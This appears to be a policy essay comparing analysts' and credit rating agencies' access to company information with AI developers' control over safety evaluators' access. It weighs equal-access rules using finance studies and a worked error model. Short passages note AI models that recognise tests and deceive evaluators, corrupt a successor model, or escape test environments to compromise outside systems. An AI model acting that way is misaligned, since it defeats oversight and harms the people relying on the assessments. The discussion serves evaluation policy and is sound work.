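Managers can still privately give an analyst immaterial details that help complete a larger picture, which lawyers call the mosaic theory. Suppose an analyst counts the cars outside 40 of a furniture chain's 400 stores and finds 10% fewer than last year, but doesn't know whether those stores are typical. A manager then mentions that the chain was repaving parking lots in that region. The manager can say this privately because nobody would trade the shares on the repaving alone. But the analyst can now infer that the drop is probably local and that a gloomy sales forecast would be a mistake.

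The manager can give this detail to one analyst and not to another, so the rule left managers a smaller favor they could still legally give. Analysts seem to value it. *Inside the “Black Box” of Sell-Side Financial Analysts* (Brown, Call and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 365 analysts, and private communication with management ranked as more useful for their forecasts and recommendations than their own primary research or companies' recent financial reports.

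### Who gets to ask questions on earnings calls

Companies hold a conference call each quarter to present their results and take analysts' questions. Outsiders can listen, so the answers are public, but the company knows who has dialed in and decides who gets to speak. A public answer can still help the person who asked more than anyone else. The analyst with the car counts could ask about parking lots, and rivals without the counts wouldn't be able to use the answer.

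Mayew (2008), in *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls*, studied call transcripts from after Regulation FD and found that analysts with more favorable recommendations were more likely to ask a question. Analysts who downgraded a stock lost some of their access, but only if they were less prestigious. Managers may have been reluctant to offend analysts whom many investors followed.

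*Playing Favorites* (Cohen, Lou and Malloy, 2014) confirmed the pattern in calls by 3,167 companies from 2003 to 2011. An analyst covering a company had a 37% chance of asking a question on a given call. A recommendation one notch more favorable, such as "buy" instead of "hold", raised that chance by about five percentage points, even among analysts covering the same company in the same quarter.

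The transcripts show who asked questions but not who wanted to, and perhaps critics of a company are less eager to speak. But the companies' later results make deliberate selection more likely. Companies that favored bullish analysts went on to have more bad earnings surprises and had to correct their accounts more often. They also tended to issue shares in the following quarter, while their executives sold more of their own. In April 2007, for example, the packaging company Sealed Air took questions from analysts who rated its stock particularly highly, and they mostly complimented the company. Three months later it missed expectations, and its shares fell 7%.

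Favored analysts benefited in return. Those who asked questions made more accurate forecasts afterward, while those who didn't ask showed no such improvement. Access may also have helped their careers. *Do Analysts and their Employers Value Access to Management?* (2016) found that when brokerages closed, analysts whom managers had often called on early did better in the job market than their colleagues. Part of this advantage probably reflects skill, since managers may also prefer to hear from good analysts.

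### Private calls and conferences

Most contact between managers and analysts leaves no public trace. For *Private Interaction Between Firm Management and Sell-Side Analysts* (Soltes, 2013), one large company agreed to record all its private contacts with analysts from November 2010 to October 2011 and share the records. It recorded 75 contacts, mostly phone calls. Someone searching public databases and press releases would have found only 21% of them.

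Under an internal policy, the company's managers would not travel with analysts who rated the stock unfavorably, appear at their events, or join them on road shows, which are tours where managers meet a brokerage's clients. This is more direct evidence of favoritism than anything researchers could infer from forecasts before 2000. During the year, about 80% of the ratings were "buy" or "strong buy", and the rest were neutral. Soltes notes that fear of losing access may have pushed ratings up, though the company may also have been a good investment. Analysts with a "buy" rating were more likely to have private contact in a given month, but those with a "strong buy" rating showed no clear pattern.

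The policy withheld opportunities to bring clients and managers together, which can be valuable to an analyst even if the manager says nothing new. The clients may also learn something from the meetings. *What Are We Meeting For?* (Solomon and Soltes, 2015) used one company's records of its meetings with investors and found that investors who met managers privately made better-informed trades.

It is less clear whether private contact improved analysts' own forecasts. Soltes compared 173 forecasts before and after a contact. The average error fell from 3.8% to 3.6%, a difference that could easily have been chance. Analysts also took 26 days on average to update their forecasts, and they would probably have acted sooner if they had learned something important about earnings.

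A much larger study, *Access to management and the informativeness of analyst research* (Green, Jame and colleagues, 2014), found a benefit. It examined 2,749 investor conferences that brokerages hosted between 2004 and 2010. The host's analyst spends time with visiting managers in small meetings and at dinners, while analysts from other brokerages rarely attend. In the three months after a conference, the host's forecasts were 5% more accurate than those of other analysts. Its recommendation changes also moved share prices by about 0.8 percentage points more, after adjusting for differences between the analysts and companies.

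The two studies are more consistent than they seem. A fall in error from 3.8% to 3.6% is also an improvement of about 5%, and one company's records are too few to distinguish an effect of that size from luck. The comparisons differ too, since Soltes followed the same analysts over time, while Green and colleagues compared hosts with others. Brokerages might also invite companies that their analysts already understand well, but that wouldn't explain why the advantage was largest just after the conference.

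The conference study shows that access was still worth having, which gave analysts a reason to protect it. The evidence that they gave praise in exchange for access comes from the earnings calls and the policy in Soltes' records, not from the conference study.

### The Siebel and AT&T cases

The value of private contact also depended on how strictly the SEC enforced the rule. In 2002 the software company Siebel Systems paid $250,000 to settle charges that its chief executive had given an upbeat outlook at an invitation-only conference (SEC, *Siebel Systems, Inc*, 2002). The SEC soon accused the company again, because its finance chief had told investors at a private meeting and a private dinner on April 30, 2003, that business activity was "good" or "better" and that the pipeline of possible sales was "growing" or "building". Some attendees bought shares soon afterward, and the price rose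 8%.

In *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Siebel Systems, Inc* (2005), a federal district court in New York dismissed the first Regulation FD case to be litigated. The judge compared the private remarks with full transcripts of the company's public statements and found that they added nothing material. Under the ruling, managers could give their general impressions in private, and a jump in the share price didn't prove that they had revealed anything important. WilmerHale's *Corporate and Securities Law Update* (2005) reports that the judge called the SEC's approach "overly aggressive" and warned of a chilling effect. But Dorsey's *Regulation FD Slapdown for SEC* (2005) points to a footnote in which the court said that even a wink or a nod could break the rule if it added material information.

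The SEC brought no further Regulation FD cases for two years. *The Effect of Corporate Disclosure Regulation on Managers' Private Communications* (Ali, Durney and colleagues, 2022) compared how far share prices moved around the time of analysts' forecasts and recommendations in the year before the ruling and the year after. The typical movement rose by 0.09 percentage points, compared with the 0.76 points that companies' own announcements added. It did not rise significantly for foreign companies exempt from the rule.

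The increase was larger when analysts mentioned a recent meeting with management, so private conversations probably caused at least part of it. Some of what managers revealed was probably legal under the mosaic theory, since inexperienced analysts, who had less knowledge to combine it with, gained less from the ruling. But analysts' reports became especially informative in the two days before companies made certain filings that can follow an accidental leak, which suggests that some of the information was material.

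By this measure, selective disclosure returned to about its level before Regulation FD and stayed there for about five years. It then declined, perhaps because the SEC began bringing more cases. The rule's effect therefore seems to have depended heavily on whether managers expected the SEC to enforce it.

The AT&T case involved specific figures rather than general impressions. In March 2016, AT&T learned that weak smartphone sales would leave its revenue more than $1 billion below analysts' estimates. According to the SEC's complaint, as described in Debevoise's *AT&T Settles Long Running Regulation FD Case* (2022), the finance chief told the head of investor relations to "work the analysts" whose estimates were still too high. AT&T staff called analysts at about 20 firms and disclosed internal sales figures. The analysts cut their forecasts, and AT&T's revenue beat the new average forecast.

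AT&T and three employees challenged the rule itself. Mondaq's *SEC Settles Regulation FD Matter with AT&T* reports that the court rejected these challenges and ordered a trial unless the parties settled. In December 2022 AT&T agreed to pay $6.25 million, which the SEC (2022) called the largest penalty in a Regulation FD case. The three employees paid $25,000 each, and none of the defendants admitted the allegations.

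If the SEC's account is right, AT&T used private information to persuade analysts to lower their forecasts, much as managers before 2000 seem to have wanted beatable forecasts just before an announcement. The analysts may have been sincere, since the figures they heard were true. Their new forecasts were more accurate, but they also helped AT&T avoid a public disappointment.

### Whether forecasts became less optimistic

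If analysts had been optimistic partly to get information from companies, banning companies from sharing it selectively should have made analysts less optimistic. This is hard to test because regulators also acted against investment banking conflicts soon after Regulation FD. In the Global Settlement, which they announced in December 2002 and completed in April 2003, ten large banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion and to separate their analysts from their investment bankers. Two more banks joined in 2004.

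Hovakimian and Saenyasiri (2010), in *Conflicts of Interest and Analyst Behavior*, tried to separate the effects of the two reforms using annual earnings forecasts for 7,315 companies from 1996 to 2006. They measured optimism as a share of the stock price, first without adjustments and then controlling for the economy and for differences among companies and among analysts.

| Period | Average optimism | On a $50 share | Adjusted change from before Regulation FD |
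|---|---|---|---|
| Before Regulation FD | 1.72% | 86 cents | |
| Between Regulation FD and the Settlement | 1.97% | 99 cents | Down 0.24 points (12 cents) |
| After the Settlement | 0.41% | 21 cents | Down 0.96 points (48 cents) |

Both adjusted figures are relative to the years before Regulation FD, so the difference between them, 0.72 points, is the further fall after the Settlement. This was three times the fall after Regulation FD.

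The first fall is also less certain. Unadjusted optimism rose after Regulation FD, which Hovakimian and Saenyasiri attribute to the weak economy. The share of observations from companies with losses rose from 16% to 26%, and forecasts for such companies usually turn out much too high. Falling profits also became more common. By the study's estimates, these two changes alone would have raised average optimism by about 0.7 points. The estimated effect of the rule therefore depends on an adjustment about three times its size, and a modest error in that adjustment could eliminate the effect.

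The decline was concentrated among small companies and those with few analysts, where private information should have been worth most. This pattern is better support for an effect, and it matches the prediction of Lim's model, in which analysts trade optimism for information. The overall result also held when the researchers included only analysts who had covered the same company in all three periods.

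The fall in optimism after the Settlement is large with or without the adjustments, but the Settlement may not have caused all of it. Congress and the stock exchanges had introduced rules on analysts' conflicts in mid-2002, and Hovakimian and Saenyasiri say that the effects of these rules can't be separated from the Settlement's. Optimism fell about as much at firms that hadn't signed the Settlement. Those firms may have feared prosecution, or the rules that covered the whole industry may have caused most of the fall. Other research that Hovakimian and Saenyasiri cite found that the share of "buy" recommendations began to fall in mid-2000, before any of these reforms took effect.

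The Siebel ruling revived private disclosure in late 2005. If the desire for information was enough to make analysts optimistic, their optimism should have started to return, but the median forecast for 2006 was neither too high nor too low. The data end too soon after the ruling to be conclusive, but they suggest that banking conflicts had influenced forecasts more than access had.

Recommendations may have changed less. In *Analyst Recommendations Respond More Symmetrically to Major News after Regulation FD*, Chen and Palmon studied how analysts reacted to large share price movements. Before 2001, analysts downgraded stocks more often than they upgraded them after a sharp fall, as if they had been holding back bad news until it became public. This imbalance was weaker from 2001 to 2019. The study can't show which reform was responsible, and it reviews other work that found little reduction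 in favoritism toward banking clients at firms outside the Settlement.

This difference between forecasts and recommendations fits what managers rewarded, since the earnings-call studies and the policy in Soltes' records both concern ratings. Analysts could therefore have stopped inflating their earnings forecasts while still avoiding a "sell" rating that would exclude them from the next road show.

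### Saying "buy" in public and "sell" in private

An analyst can also be more optimistic in public reports than in private advice. Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2022), in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?*, studied this in China, where fund managers vote in a competition to choose star analysts. Winners receive higher bonuses and have better chances of promotion.

The researchers couldn't hear what analysts told fund managers, so they looked for cases in which an analyst publicly recommended a stock while a fund manager was selling it. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile in this behavior went with a 10% increase in the chance that the manager ranked the analyst first. If the manager had simply disagreed with the analyst, these cases should have made the manager less likely to vote for the analyst. The link was stronger when the manager had less skill in the industry,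 and so needed advice more, and when the manager's firm already did business with the analyst's brokerage.

The private advice seems to have been good. Among stocks an analyst publicly recommended, those bought by the managers who voted for the analyst beat those they sold by about 2.5 percentage points over roughly the next two months. The stocks these managers sold still rose about 1% around the public recommendation, apparently because investors who knew only the public rating bought them, but lost most of that gain within 40 trading days.

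A company's influence over analysts can't fully explain this pattern, because the analysts' rewards came from fund managers. Hirshleifer and colleagues think analysts were adding noise to their public ratings as well as making them more favorable. An analyst who rates both a strong stock and a weak one "buy" can still sell fund managers the knowledge of which is stronger.

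## Credit rating agencies: confidential access with public ratings

Regulation FD restricted what companies could tell stock analysts but expressly allowed companies to keep sharing confidential information with credit rating agencies. These agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts and publish a letter grade, with AAA the highest, without showing investors the confidential information. Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch dominate the business. *Are bond ratings informative?* (Ederington, Goh and colleagues, 2018) quotes a 2010 letter in which S&P said that the private information it receives frequently includes budgets, forecasts and advance notice of mergers.

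A rating agency is therefore more like METR at Anthropic than a stock analyst is. Both see confidential evidence and publish conclusions that outsiders can't fully check. But borrowers usually pay the agencies, whereas METR takes no money from developers. Researchers can also eventually test credit ratings by counting how many borrowers defaulted.

### Why the SEC exempted the agencies

The SEC's exemption in 2000 covered firms whose main business was issuing credit ratings. It applied only if the company disclosed the information solely to help the agency develop a rating, and the agency made its ratings public. The SEC reasoned that agencies, like the media, "have a mission of public disclosure", and it knew of no cases of selective disclosure involving them. It had worried that analysts would flatter companies to keep their access, but it didn't mention this worry when explaining the exemption.

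There was also a legal reason for the exemption. Gibson Dunn (2010), a law firm that advised Moody's on the exemption, explains that the leading agencies had voluntarily registered as investment advisers. Regulation FD covers investment advisers, so without an exemption companies might have had to stop sharing confidential information with the agencies.

A letter grade also protects secrets better than an analyst's report. Suppose a manufacturer tells an agency that it will probably lose its largest customer. The agency can lower the rating one step, and investors learn that the company has become riskier without competitors learning which customer is leaving. An analyst who cut a sales forecast by 30% would reveal much more.

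### Whether exclusive access made ratings more informative

The exemption created a natural test of the value of confidential access. Before Regulation FD, an analyst and an agency might both have heard that a company was in trouble. The analyst's clients would have sold their shares, so a later downgrade would have given the market little new information. After the rule, the agency might be the only outsider who knew, and investors would learn of the trouble from its downgrade.

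*Informational effects of regulation FD* (Jorion, Liu and Shi, 2005) tested this by measuring how share prices responded to rating changes. It found that both downgrades and upgrades had a much greater effect after the rule took effect. *Does the Early Bird Get the Worm?* (Chakravarty, Chiyachantana and Lee, 2008) found a similar result with Moody's ratings from January 1997 to September 2004. It also found larger effects when Moody's put a company on its watchlist, a public notice that the rating might soon change.

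The timing makes this result less certain. Jorion and colleagues' data ran from 1998 to 2002, so the period after the rule included a recession and the collapses of Enron and WorldCom. A downgrade may frighten shareholders more when large companies are failing. But that wouldn't easily explain the stronger response to upgrades.

Investors' trust in the agencies also affects how share prices respond to downgrades. *When did the stock market start to react less to downgrades* (Marandola and Mossucca, 2016) covers 657 US-listed companies downgraded between 1999 and 2011. Their share prices began to respond less in 2003, after the agencies had failed to foresee the defaults of Enron and WorldCom and the SEC had published a critical report on them. The exemption hadn't changed, so the agencies could have known as much as before even though investors gave their downgrades less weight.

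Bond prices don't support the theory as well as share prices do. If confidential information had become more valuable to bond investors, bond yields should have responded more strongly to rating changes after the rule. But Poon and Evans (2013), in *Regulation Fair Disclosure's Effect on the Information Content of Bond Rating Changes*, found that the response to downgrades became significantly weaker for the smallest companies. They found only weak evidence that the rule affected the response to upgrades.

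### The repeal, and how agencies kept their access

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies had given high ratings to mortgage securities that later caused large losses. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 overhauled regulation of the agencies and gave the SEC 90 days to remove their exemption from Regulation FD. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Removes Credit Rating Agency Exemption From Regulation FD* (2010), the SEC did so without first publishing a proposal, because Congress had left it no choice. The change took effect on October 4.

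This was an odd remedy for inflated ratings, since having less information doesn't make an agency stricter. It also had little legal effect. A 2006 law had already excluded agencies registered with the SEC from the definition of an investment adviser, so Gibson Dunn argued that Regulation FD no longer covered them. The agencies also said that the confidentiality clauses in their contracts with borrowers would qualify them for the rule's general exemption for anyone who agrees to keep information confidential. Some other lawyers doubted that Congress would be satisfied if the agencies' access continued unchanged.

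Companies may still have become more careful about what they shared. *How Dodd-Frank’s Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating Issuance* (Ali, Li and Kyung, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) argues that legal uncertainty gave managers an excuse to withhold bad news while still sharing good news. If so, agencies would have had to learn more of the bad news from public earnings announcements. In data from 2006 to 2014, downgrades did become more likely to come in the five days after an earnings announcement.

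Managers' silence is one possible reason. Another is that Dodd-Frank increased the agencies' legal liability for inaccurate ratings. An agency that heard bad news in private might have waited for the published earnings to confirm it, so its downgrade would have come at the same time as if managers had told it nothing.

Ederington and colleagues applied a test like Jorion and colleagues' to the repeal. They compared how prices responded to S&P's rating actions in the 32 months before and after it, excluding cases where other important company news came out at about the same time.

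| Average price response | Before the repeal | After the repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, after a downgrade | −2.26% | −0.52% |
| Shares, after a warning of a possible downgrade | −3.81% | −0.18% |
| Typical bond, after a downgrade | −0.54% | −0.41% |

After the repeal, neither share price response differed significantly from zero, while the bond response didn't change significantly. Ederington and colleagues conclude that the agencies had been passing on private information and largely lost access to it when the exemption ended. They attribute the continuing bond response to regulation, because many banks, insurers and pension funds can hold only highly rated bonds. A downgrade can force them to sell even if it contains no new information. When a rating crossed the boundary between investment grade and speculative grade, where such rules often apply, bond prices moved especially sharply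 but share prices did not.

Regulation can explain why bonds still responded to downgrades, but not why the study found no decline in that response. If downgrades had also contained private information, the response should have shrunk when that information disappeared. Perhaps the study missed a decline, since only 281 companies had usable bond prices.

The period before the repeal also included the worst of the financial crisis, because it began in February 2008. Ederington and colleagues found similar results when they adjusted for how much each share price normally moved, but they measured normal movement over a year that ended six months before the rating change. For a downgrade in October 2008, that year was mostly before the worst of the panic.

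Agencies' own behavior may have changed too. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* that agencies issued lower ratings, more false warnings and less informative downgrades after the Act. They think agencies became more protective of their reputations. If an agency downgrades sound companies to avoid blame, its downgrades will move share prices less, even if managers tell it as much as before.

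The studies of the exemption and its repeal have consistent results, which makes it more likely that confidential access made ratings more informative. They can't show whether it made agencies more lenient or more candid, because a downgrade that moves the share price by 2% gives investors new information even though the new rating may still be too high.

### What changed when borrowers began to pay

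Until the 1970s, investors paid for ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the four-year gap to test whether charging issuers raised ratings.

"Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings? Historical Evidence" compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the two agencies' ratings no longer differed. Because both agencies were rating the same bonds, an improvement in companies' finances couldn't explain why S&P's ratings caught up.

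In an earlier summary, Jiang and colleagues (2011) put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The rise reduced the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, as we'd expect if the agency was trying to please its customers.

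The comparison doesn't show which ratings were right. S&P might have been too strict while investors paid, since investors have interests too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that raters favor the interests of the investors who pay them. Issuers may also have told S&P more once they were its customers, in which case access and payment changed together. But better information should have lowered some ratings and raised others. The rise was concentrated where the conflict of interest was greatest, so payment seems the better explanation.

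### Telling the effects of access and payment apart

Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, probably had less confidential information than its larger rivals, because the SEC's original exemption applied only to agencies that published their ratings, not to those that sold them only to subscribers. Yet two studies that Marandola and Mossucca review found that its ratings were timelier and more accurate than those of S&P, Moody's and Fitch, both before and after it gained official recognition. Here, the benefits of having investors as customers seem to have outweighed those of privileged access. Another study they review found that S&P's ratings improved for companies that Egan-Jones also covered.

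Long relationships can combine access with commercial pressure. An agency that has rated a company for many years may have private information that justifies rating it above similar companies. If so, companies with long relationships should default less often than similar companies without them. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with long relationships received better ratings but did not have lower default rates. The ratings advantage was larger for companies with more incentive to manipulate the information they gave agencies or to press for higher ratings.

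This suggests that an agency can be too generous without intending to be. A company that has dealt with the same agency for ten years knows which figures the agency's staff ask for and which explanations they accept, so it can present itself well without offering anyone a favor. Investors seem to have noticed the generous ratings, since they demanded higher yields on these companies' bonds than the ratings implied.

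### Shopping for the best rating

Issuers can get inflated ratings even when no agency tries to please them. Suppose three agencies privately give an issuer their honest opinions of a bond. One rates it a step too high, one gets it right, and one rates it a step too low. If the issuer hires only the most favorable agency, investors see a rating that is a step too high, even though the three opinions were right on average.

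Ratings shopping inflates ratings more as the number of agencies grows. If the agencies' errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*, the best of two opinions will be too high by about 0.56*σ* on average, and the best of three by about 0.85*σ*. Inflation also increases with *σ*, so shopping works best for bonds that are hard to assess. Publishing all the opinions would remove this bias, but stricter rules on how agencies reach their opinions wouldn't, unless they made the opinions more alike.

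Kisgen and Strahan (2010), whose work Marandola and Mossucca summarize, found that a second opinion can be valuable to an issuer. In February 2003 the SEC recognized a Canadian agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS), so its ratings could count under American financial regulations. Bond yields then fell for companies that DBRS rated higher than the established agencies did, but did not rise for companies it rated lower. The effect was strongest near the investment-grade boundary.

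An issuer could therefore gain from a generous extra rating and lose little from a harsh one. This is evidence that issuers had an incentive to shop for ratings, but it doesn't show how many did. The fall in yields followed a change in the legal status of DBRS's ratings, so regulation probably mattered more than any new information the ratings gave investors.

Silent exits would let an AI developer shop among evaluators in the same way.

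### Whether agencies are harsher when nobody asked them

Agencies sometimes publish unsolicited ratings, which the issuer neither requested nor paid for. These resemble evaluations of AI models that anyone can download, because neither requires the company's cooperation. If unsolicited ratings are lower, one possible reason is that agencies are more candid when the issuer isn't paying them.

Unsolicited credit ratings tend to be lower than solicited ones. *Are unsolicited credit ratings biased downward?* found this pattern in S&P's ratings of 265 companies in 15 countries from 1998 to 2000. But the companies that hadn't asked for a rating also had weaker finances, which could explain the difference in the full sample. In Japan, unsolicited ratings remained lower even after the study accounted for this selection effect.

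Controlling for published finances may not be enough to compare solicited and unsolicited ratings fairly. Zhao, Moreira and Wang also found that unsolicited ratings were lower after controlling for them, but they argue that companies whose performance is declining are less likely to ask for a rating. An agency that knows this may treat not asking as a bad sign, and it could be right.

The agency may also be cautious because it knows less. Suppose half of the companies with a certain set of public accounts deserve an A and half deserve the next grade down, BBB. An agency that sees private budgets can tell them apart, but one that sees only the accounts might give them all BBB to avoid the embarrassment of overrating a company that later fails. Its ratings would be lower on average because it lacked access, not because it was more independent.

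Later defaults help show whether the low unsolicited ratings were justified. *Solicited versus unsolicited ratings* (Gibert, 2020) cites research on banks outside the United States that S&P rated between 1996 and 2006. The banks with unsolicited ratings had lower default rates, which suggests that S&P had rated them too harshly rather than candidly.

Agencies can also have a commercial reason to be harsh. In the 1990s the US Justice Department investigated Moody's after issuers accused it of using unsolicited ratings to frighten potential clients into paying. If an agency does this, its interest in fees shapes its low ratings of companies that don't pay as much as its high ratings of those that do.

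## What an equal-access rule would do to AI safety assessments

Regulation FD lets companies share confidential information with anyone who agrees to keep it secret. Rating agencies could therefore keep their access after Congress ended their exemption. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo also accept confidentiality terms. If lawmakers copied Regulation FD word for word for AI, these evaluators would be exempt, and developers could keep choosing whom to give access.

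A rule with any effect would have to go further. It could take three forms:

- A **publication rule** would make a developer publish whatever it gives one evaluator.
- A **same-terms rule** would make it offer every qualified evaluator the same access on the same conditions, which could include confidentiality.
- A **minimum-access rule** would guarantee qualified evaluators a certain level of access by law, though a developer could still give some of them more.

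The publication rule is closest to what Regulation FD requires of companies, but it suits earnings information better than access to AI models. A company can put a sales forecast in a press release. A developer can publish test results and monitoring statistics, but it can't let everyone question its engineers, and letting everyone use an unreleased model would mean releasing it. Under this rule, the developer would probably stop offering either kind of access to anyone.

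Requiring developers to offer every qualified evaluator the same terms could reduce the access each one gets. Apollo's pilot puts six people at OpenAI for four months. If nine other qualified groups asked for the same, OpenAI would have to host 60 outsiders, and it would more likely offer all ten groups a week of queries. A developer could also comply by giving no one access, so the rule would need a legal minimum level of access.

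A minimum-access rule still lets developers give some evaluators more access than others, but it reduces what an evaluator can lose by being candid. Today, an evaluator that offends a developer could lose all access to that developer's unreleased models. Under the rule, it could lose only access above the minimum.

### A worked example

Suppose a model's true risk is a number, and evaluators publish estimates of it. A privileged evaluator sees a great deal, so the random part of its error has a variance of only 1. But it also slants its reports to keep its access, by an amount that readers can't predict, and this adds 2.25, for an average squared error of 3.25.

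An evaluator with equal but shallower access is completely candid because it has no reason to slant its reports. But its random error has a variance of 4, so it does worse than the privileged evaluator.

Several such evaluators could do better, because averaging their estimates cancels some of their mistakes. If *n* evaluators each have an error variance of *v*, and the correlation between any two evaluators' errors is *r*, the squared error of their average is

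*v* × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

A correlation of 0.5 means that half of each evaluator's variance is shared with the others, and averaging can't reduce that half. The average of five evaluators, each with a variance of 4, then has an error of 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, which is lower than the privileged evaluator's. But if developers respond to the rule by sharing less, and each evaluator's variance rises to 9 as a result, the error of the average is 5.4.

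| Arrangement | Squared error of the published estimate |
|---|---|
| One privileged evaluator | 3.25 |
| One equal-access evaluator | 4 |
| Average of five equal-access evaluators | 2.4 |
| Average of five, after developers share less | 5.4 |

The five evaluators keep their advantage until the variance rises by a little over a third. At a variance of 9, adding evaluators wouldn't help, because even a thousand would have an error of about 4.5.

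A minimum-access rule could allow both arrangements at once. If readers average the privileged evaluator's estimate with that of the five, and their errors are unrelated, the squared error falls to about 1.4. If developers reduce the five's access but the privileged evaluator keeps its own, the squared error is still only about 2.2. This is the best argument for guaranteeing a minimum instead of requiring equality, although in practice the errors would probably be related.

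### How the numbers compare with finance

In the example, privileged access cuts the variance from 4 to 1. Stock analysts gained far less from access. Those who hosted managers at investor conferences forecast about 5% more accurately than other analysts, which corresponds to a variance about 10% lower. If AI evaluators gained as little, privileged access would justify accepting only a little bias.

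Safety assessments probably gain much more from deeper access. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who can see the probabilities behind a model's answers can estimate its abilities directly, instead of asking the same question many times and counting the results. Apollo Research notes that a model might also try to corrupt its successor while the developer is using the model internally. Evaluators who had equal access only to the finished model could all miss this.

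The figure for bias, 2.25 in the example, has the weakest support. It stands for bias that varies unpredictably from one report to the next, which the financial studies of access didn't measure. Lim's effect was worth about half a cent on a $50 share, and the adjusted fall in optimism after Regulation FD was an uncertain 12 cents. Both are averages, which investors can subtract once they know them.

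Whether AI developers would share less depends on which companies they resemble. After Regulation FD, large companies mostly replaced private hints with public announcements, while small and high-technology companies shared less. OpenAI would easily find readers, unlike a small company that has lost its analysts. But its information is technical and valuable to rivals, like that of the companies with many patents, which lost the most analyst coverage. The variance therefore seems likely to increase, though the financial evidence does not show whether it would be closer to 5 or 9.

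Evaluators seem less likely than analysts to drop a developer that can't offer them exclusive information, because METR and the government institutes don't earn their income by selling exclusive findings.

The financial evidence on correlation is mildly encouraging, since in Mohanram and Sunder's early results analysts did more of their own research after the rule and made fewer mistakes in common. But AI evaluators with shallow access share a weakness that analysts didn't have. A deceptive model that recognizes tests, which Apollo Research (2026) warns about, could fool all five evaluators in the same direction. If this raised the correlation of their errors to 0.8, their average would have an error of 3.36, slightly worse than the privileged evaluator's.

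The example also assumes that equal access removes all bias, but managers kept private ways to reward favorable analysts after Regulation FD. A developer could likewise reward a favorable evaluator by answering its emails promptly and making a critical one wait two weeks. If all five evaluators wanted the same developer's goodwill and shared an unpredictable bias with a variance of 1, their error would rise from 2.4 to 3.4.

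### Where the analogy with finance breaks down

Investors can learn from past earnings that an analyst's forecasts are usually too high, and adjust for it. Estimates of catastrophic risk have no such regular check, so even a constant bias does lasting harm. In the example, readers who knew about a constant bias of 1.5 could subtract it. If they never find out, it adds 1.5², or 2.25, to the mean squared error, as much as the unpredictable bias does. The lack of a check makes dependence on developers more damaging than dependence on company managers was, and strengthens the case for equal access.

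Outsiders may be unable to use even real incidents as a check. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 that research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organizations' systems. In the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the labs for reporting this but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. Evaluators also lack an agreed method. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field.

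Some findings can eventually be tested. For example, once a model is on sale, anyone can check whether an evaluator underrated its hacking ability, but by then the evaluator's report can no longer affect the decision to release the model.

AI also has few evaluators. The average company in Ke and Yu's sample had about 21 analysts, whereas the same few groups evaluate models from one AI developer after another. A right of access doesn't train more people to evaluate models. In the example, two equal-access evaluators beat the privileged one, with an error of 3, but only narrowly. In a field this small, evaluators probably also share methods and former colleagues, which will make their mistakes more alike.

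Wider access also creates dangers that have no real parallel in finance, where a leaked earnings forecast moves a share price. An evaluator with deep access to a model's internals might be able to reconstruct parts of it, and Charnock and colleagues think this could in some cases include the weights. Leaked notes on how to get past a model's safeguards would be useful to criminals. If each evaluator independently had a 1% chance of leaking something serious, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with five evaluators and about 40% with fifty.

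Developers can lower these odds. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators examine a model through a controlled connection, so the weights stay on the developer's servers, and giving them accounts that expire automatically. Audit logs can record which files each evaluator opened. But each additional evaluator means more work to set up and supervise these controls.

The SEC's main reason for Regulation FD, fairness between investors, doesn't apply to AI evaluators. They don't trade on what they learn, and no other evaluator loses money when Anthropic shows METR its internal data. The SEC's secondary concern, that people who need access will flatter those who control it, still applies. Lawmakers would therefore have to justify an equal-access rule for AI solely by its effect on the assessments.

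These differences favor guaranteeing every evaluator a minimum level of access over giving them all the same access. Because nobody can check catastrophic risk estimates against outcomes, readers need several evaluators who don't fear losing access. But giving them all deep access would strain developers and increase the risk of leaks, and if they all had shallow access, nobody could find what only a privileged evaluator can.

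### Whether evaluators should publish their evidence

Cotra proposes that evaluators instead keep their privileged access and publish the evidence behind their conclusions. Cotra thinks the science of losing control of AI is too young for anything like an audit, because companies' safety claims are too general to verify or disprove. In this view, the field most needs far more concrete evidence, and outside investigators should work like scientists, proposing hypotheses and testing them in public.

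Published evidence makes it easier to spot evaluators who are too friendly, and Cotra expects two other benefits. One is that developers could learn from each other. Cotra often talks to researchers at AI companies who read rivals' risk reports to see how they handle problems such as monitoring, but the reports usually lack enough detail to be useful. Competitors find it socially and legally hard to share such details in private, and past attempts have been difficult.

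The other benefit is that outside scientists could help set safety standards. They can barely take part now because they know so much less than the companies. They would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone, but they gain less from rapid progress than a developer's employees do. Cotra therefore expects that standards would balance safety and speed very differently if outsiders had a say.

Developers' strongest reason for confidentiality is that rivals could use the information to speed up, which conflicts with Cotra's hope that developers will learn from each other. Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence in November for this reason. Both positions make sense if they concern different information. Rivals could become safer by learning how a company catches misbehaving agents, without learning how it trains models more efficiently, which would help them race. But a single finding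 can contain both kinds of information, since an evaluator who wants to explain why a training run taught a model to deceive may have to describe how the run worked.

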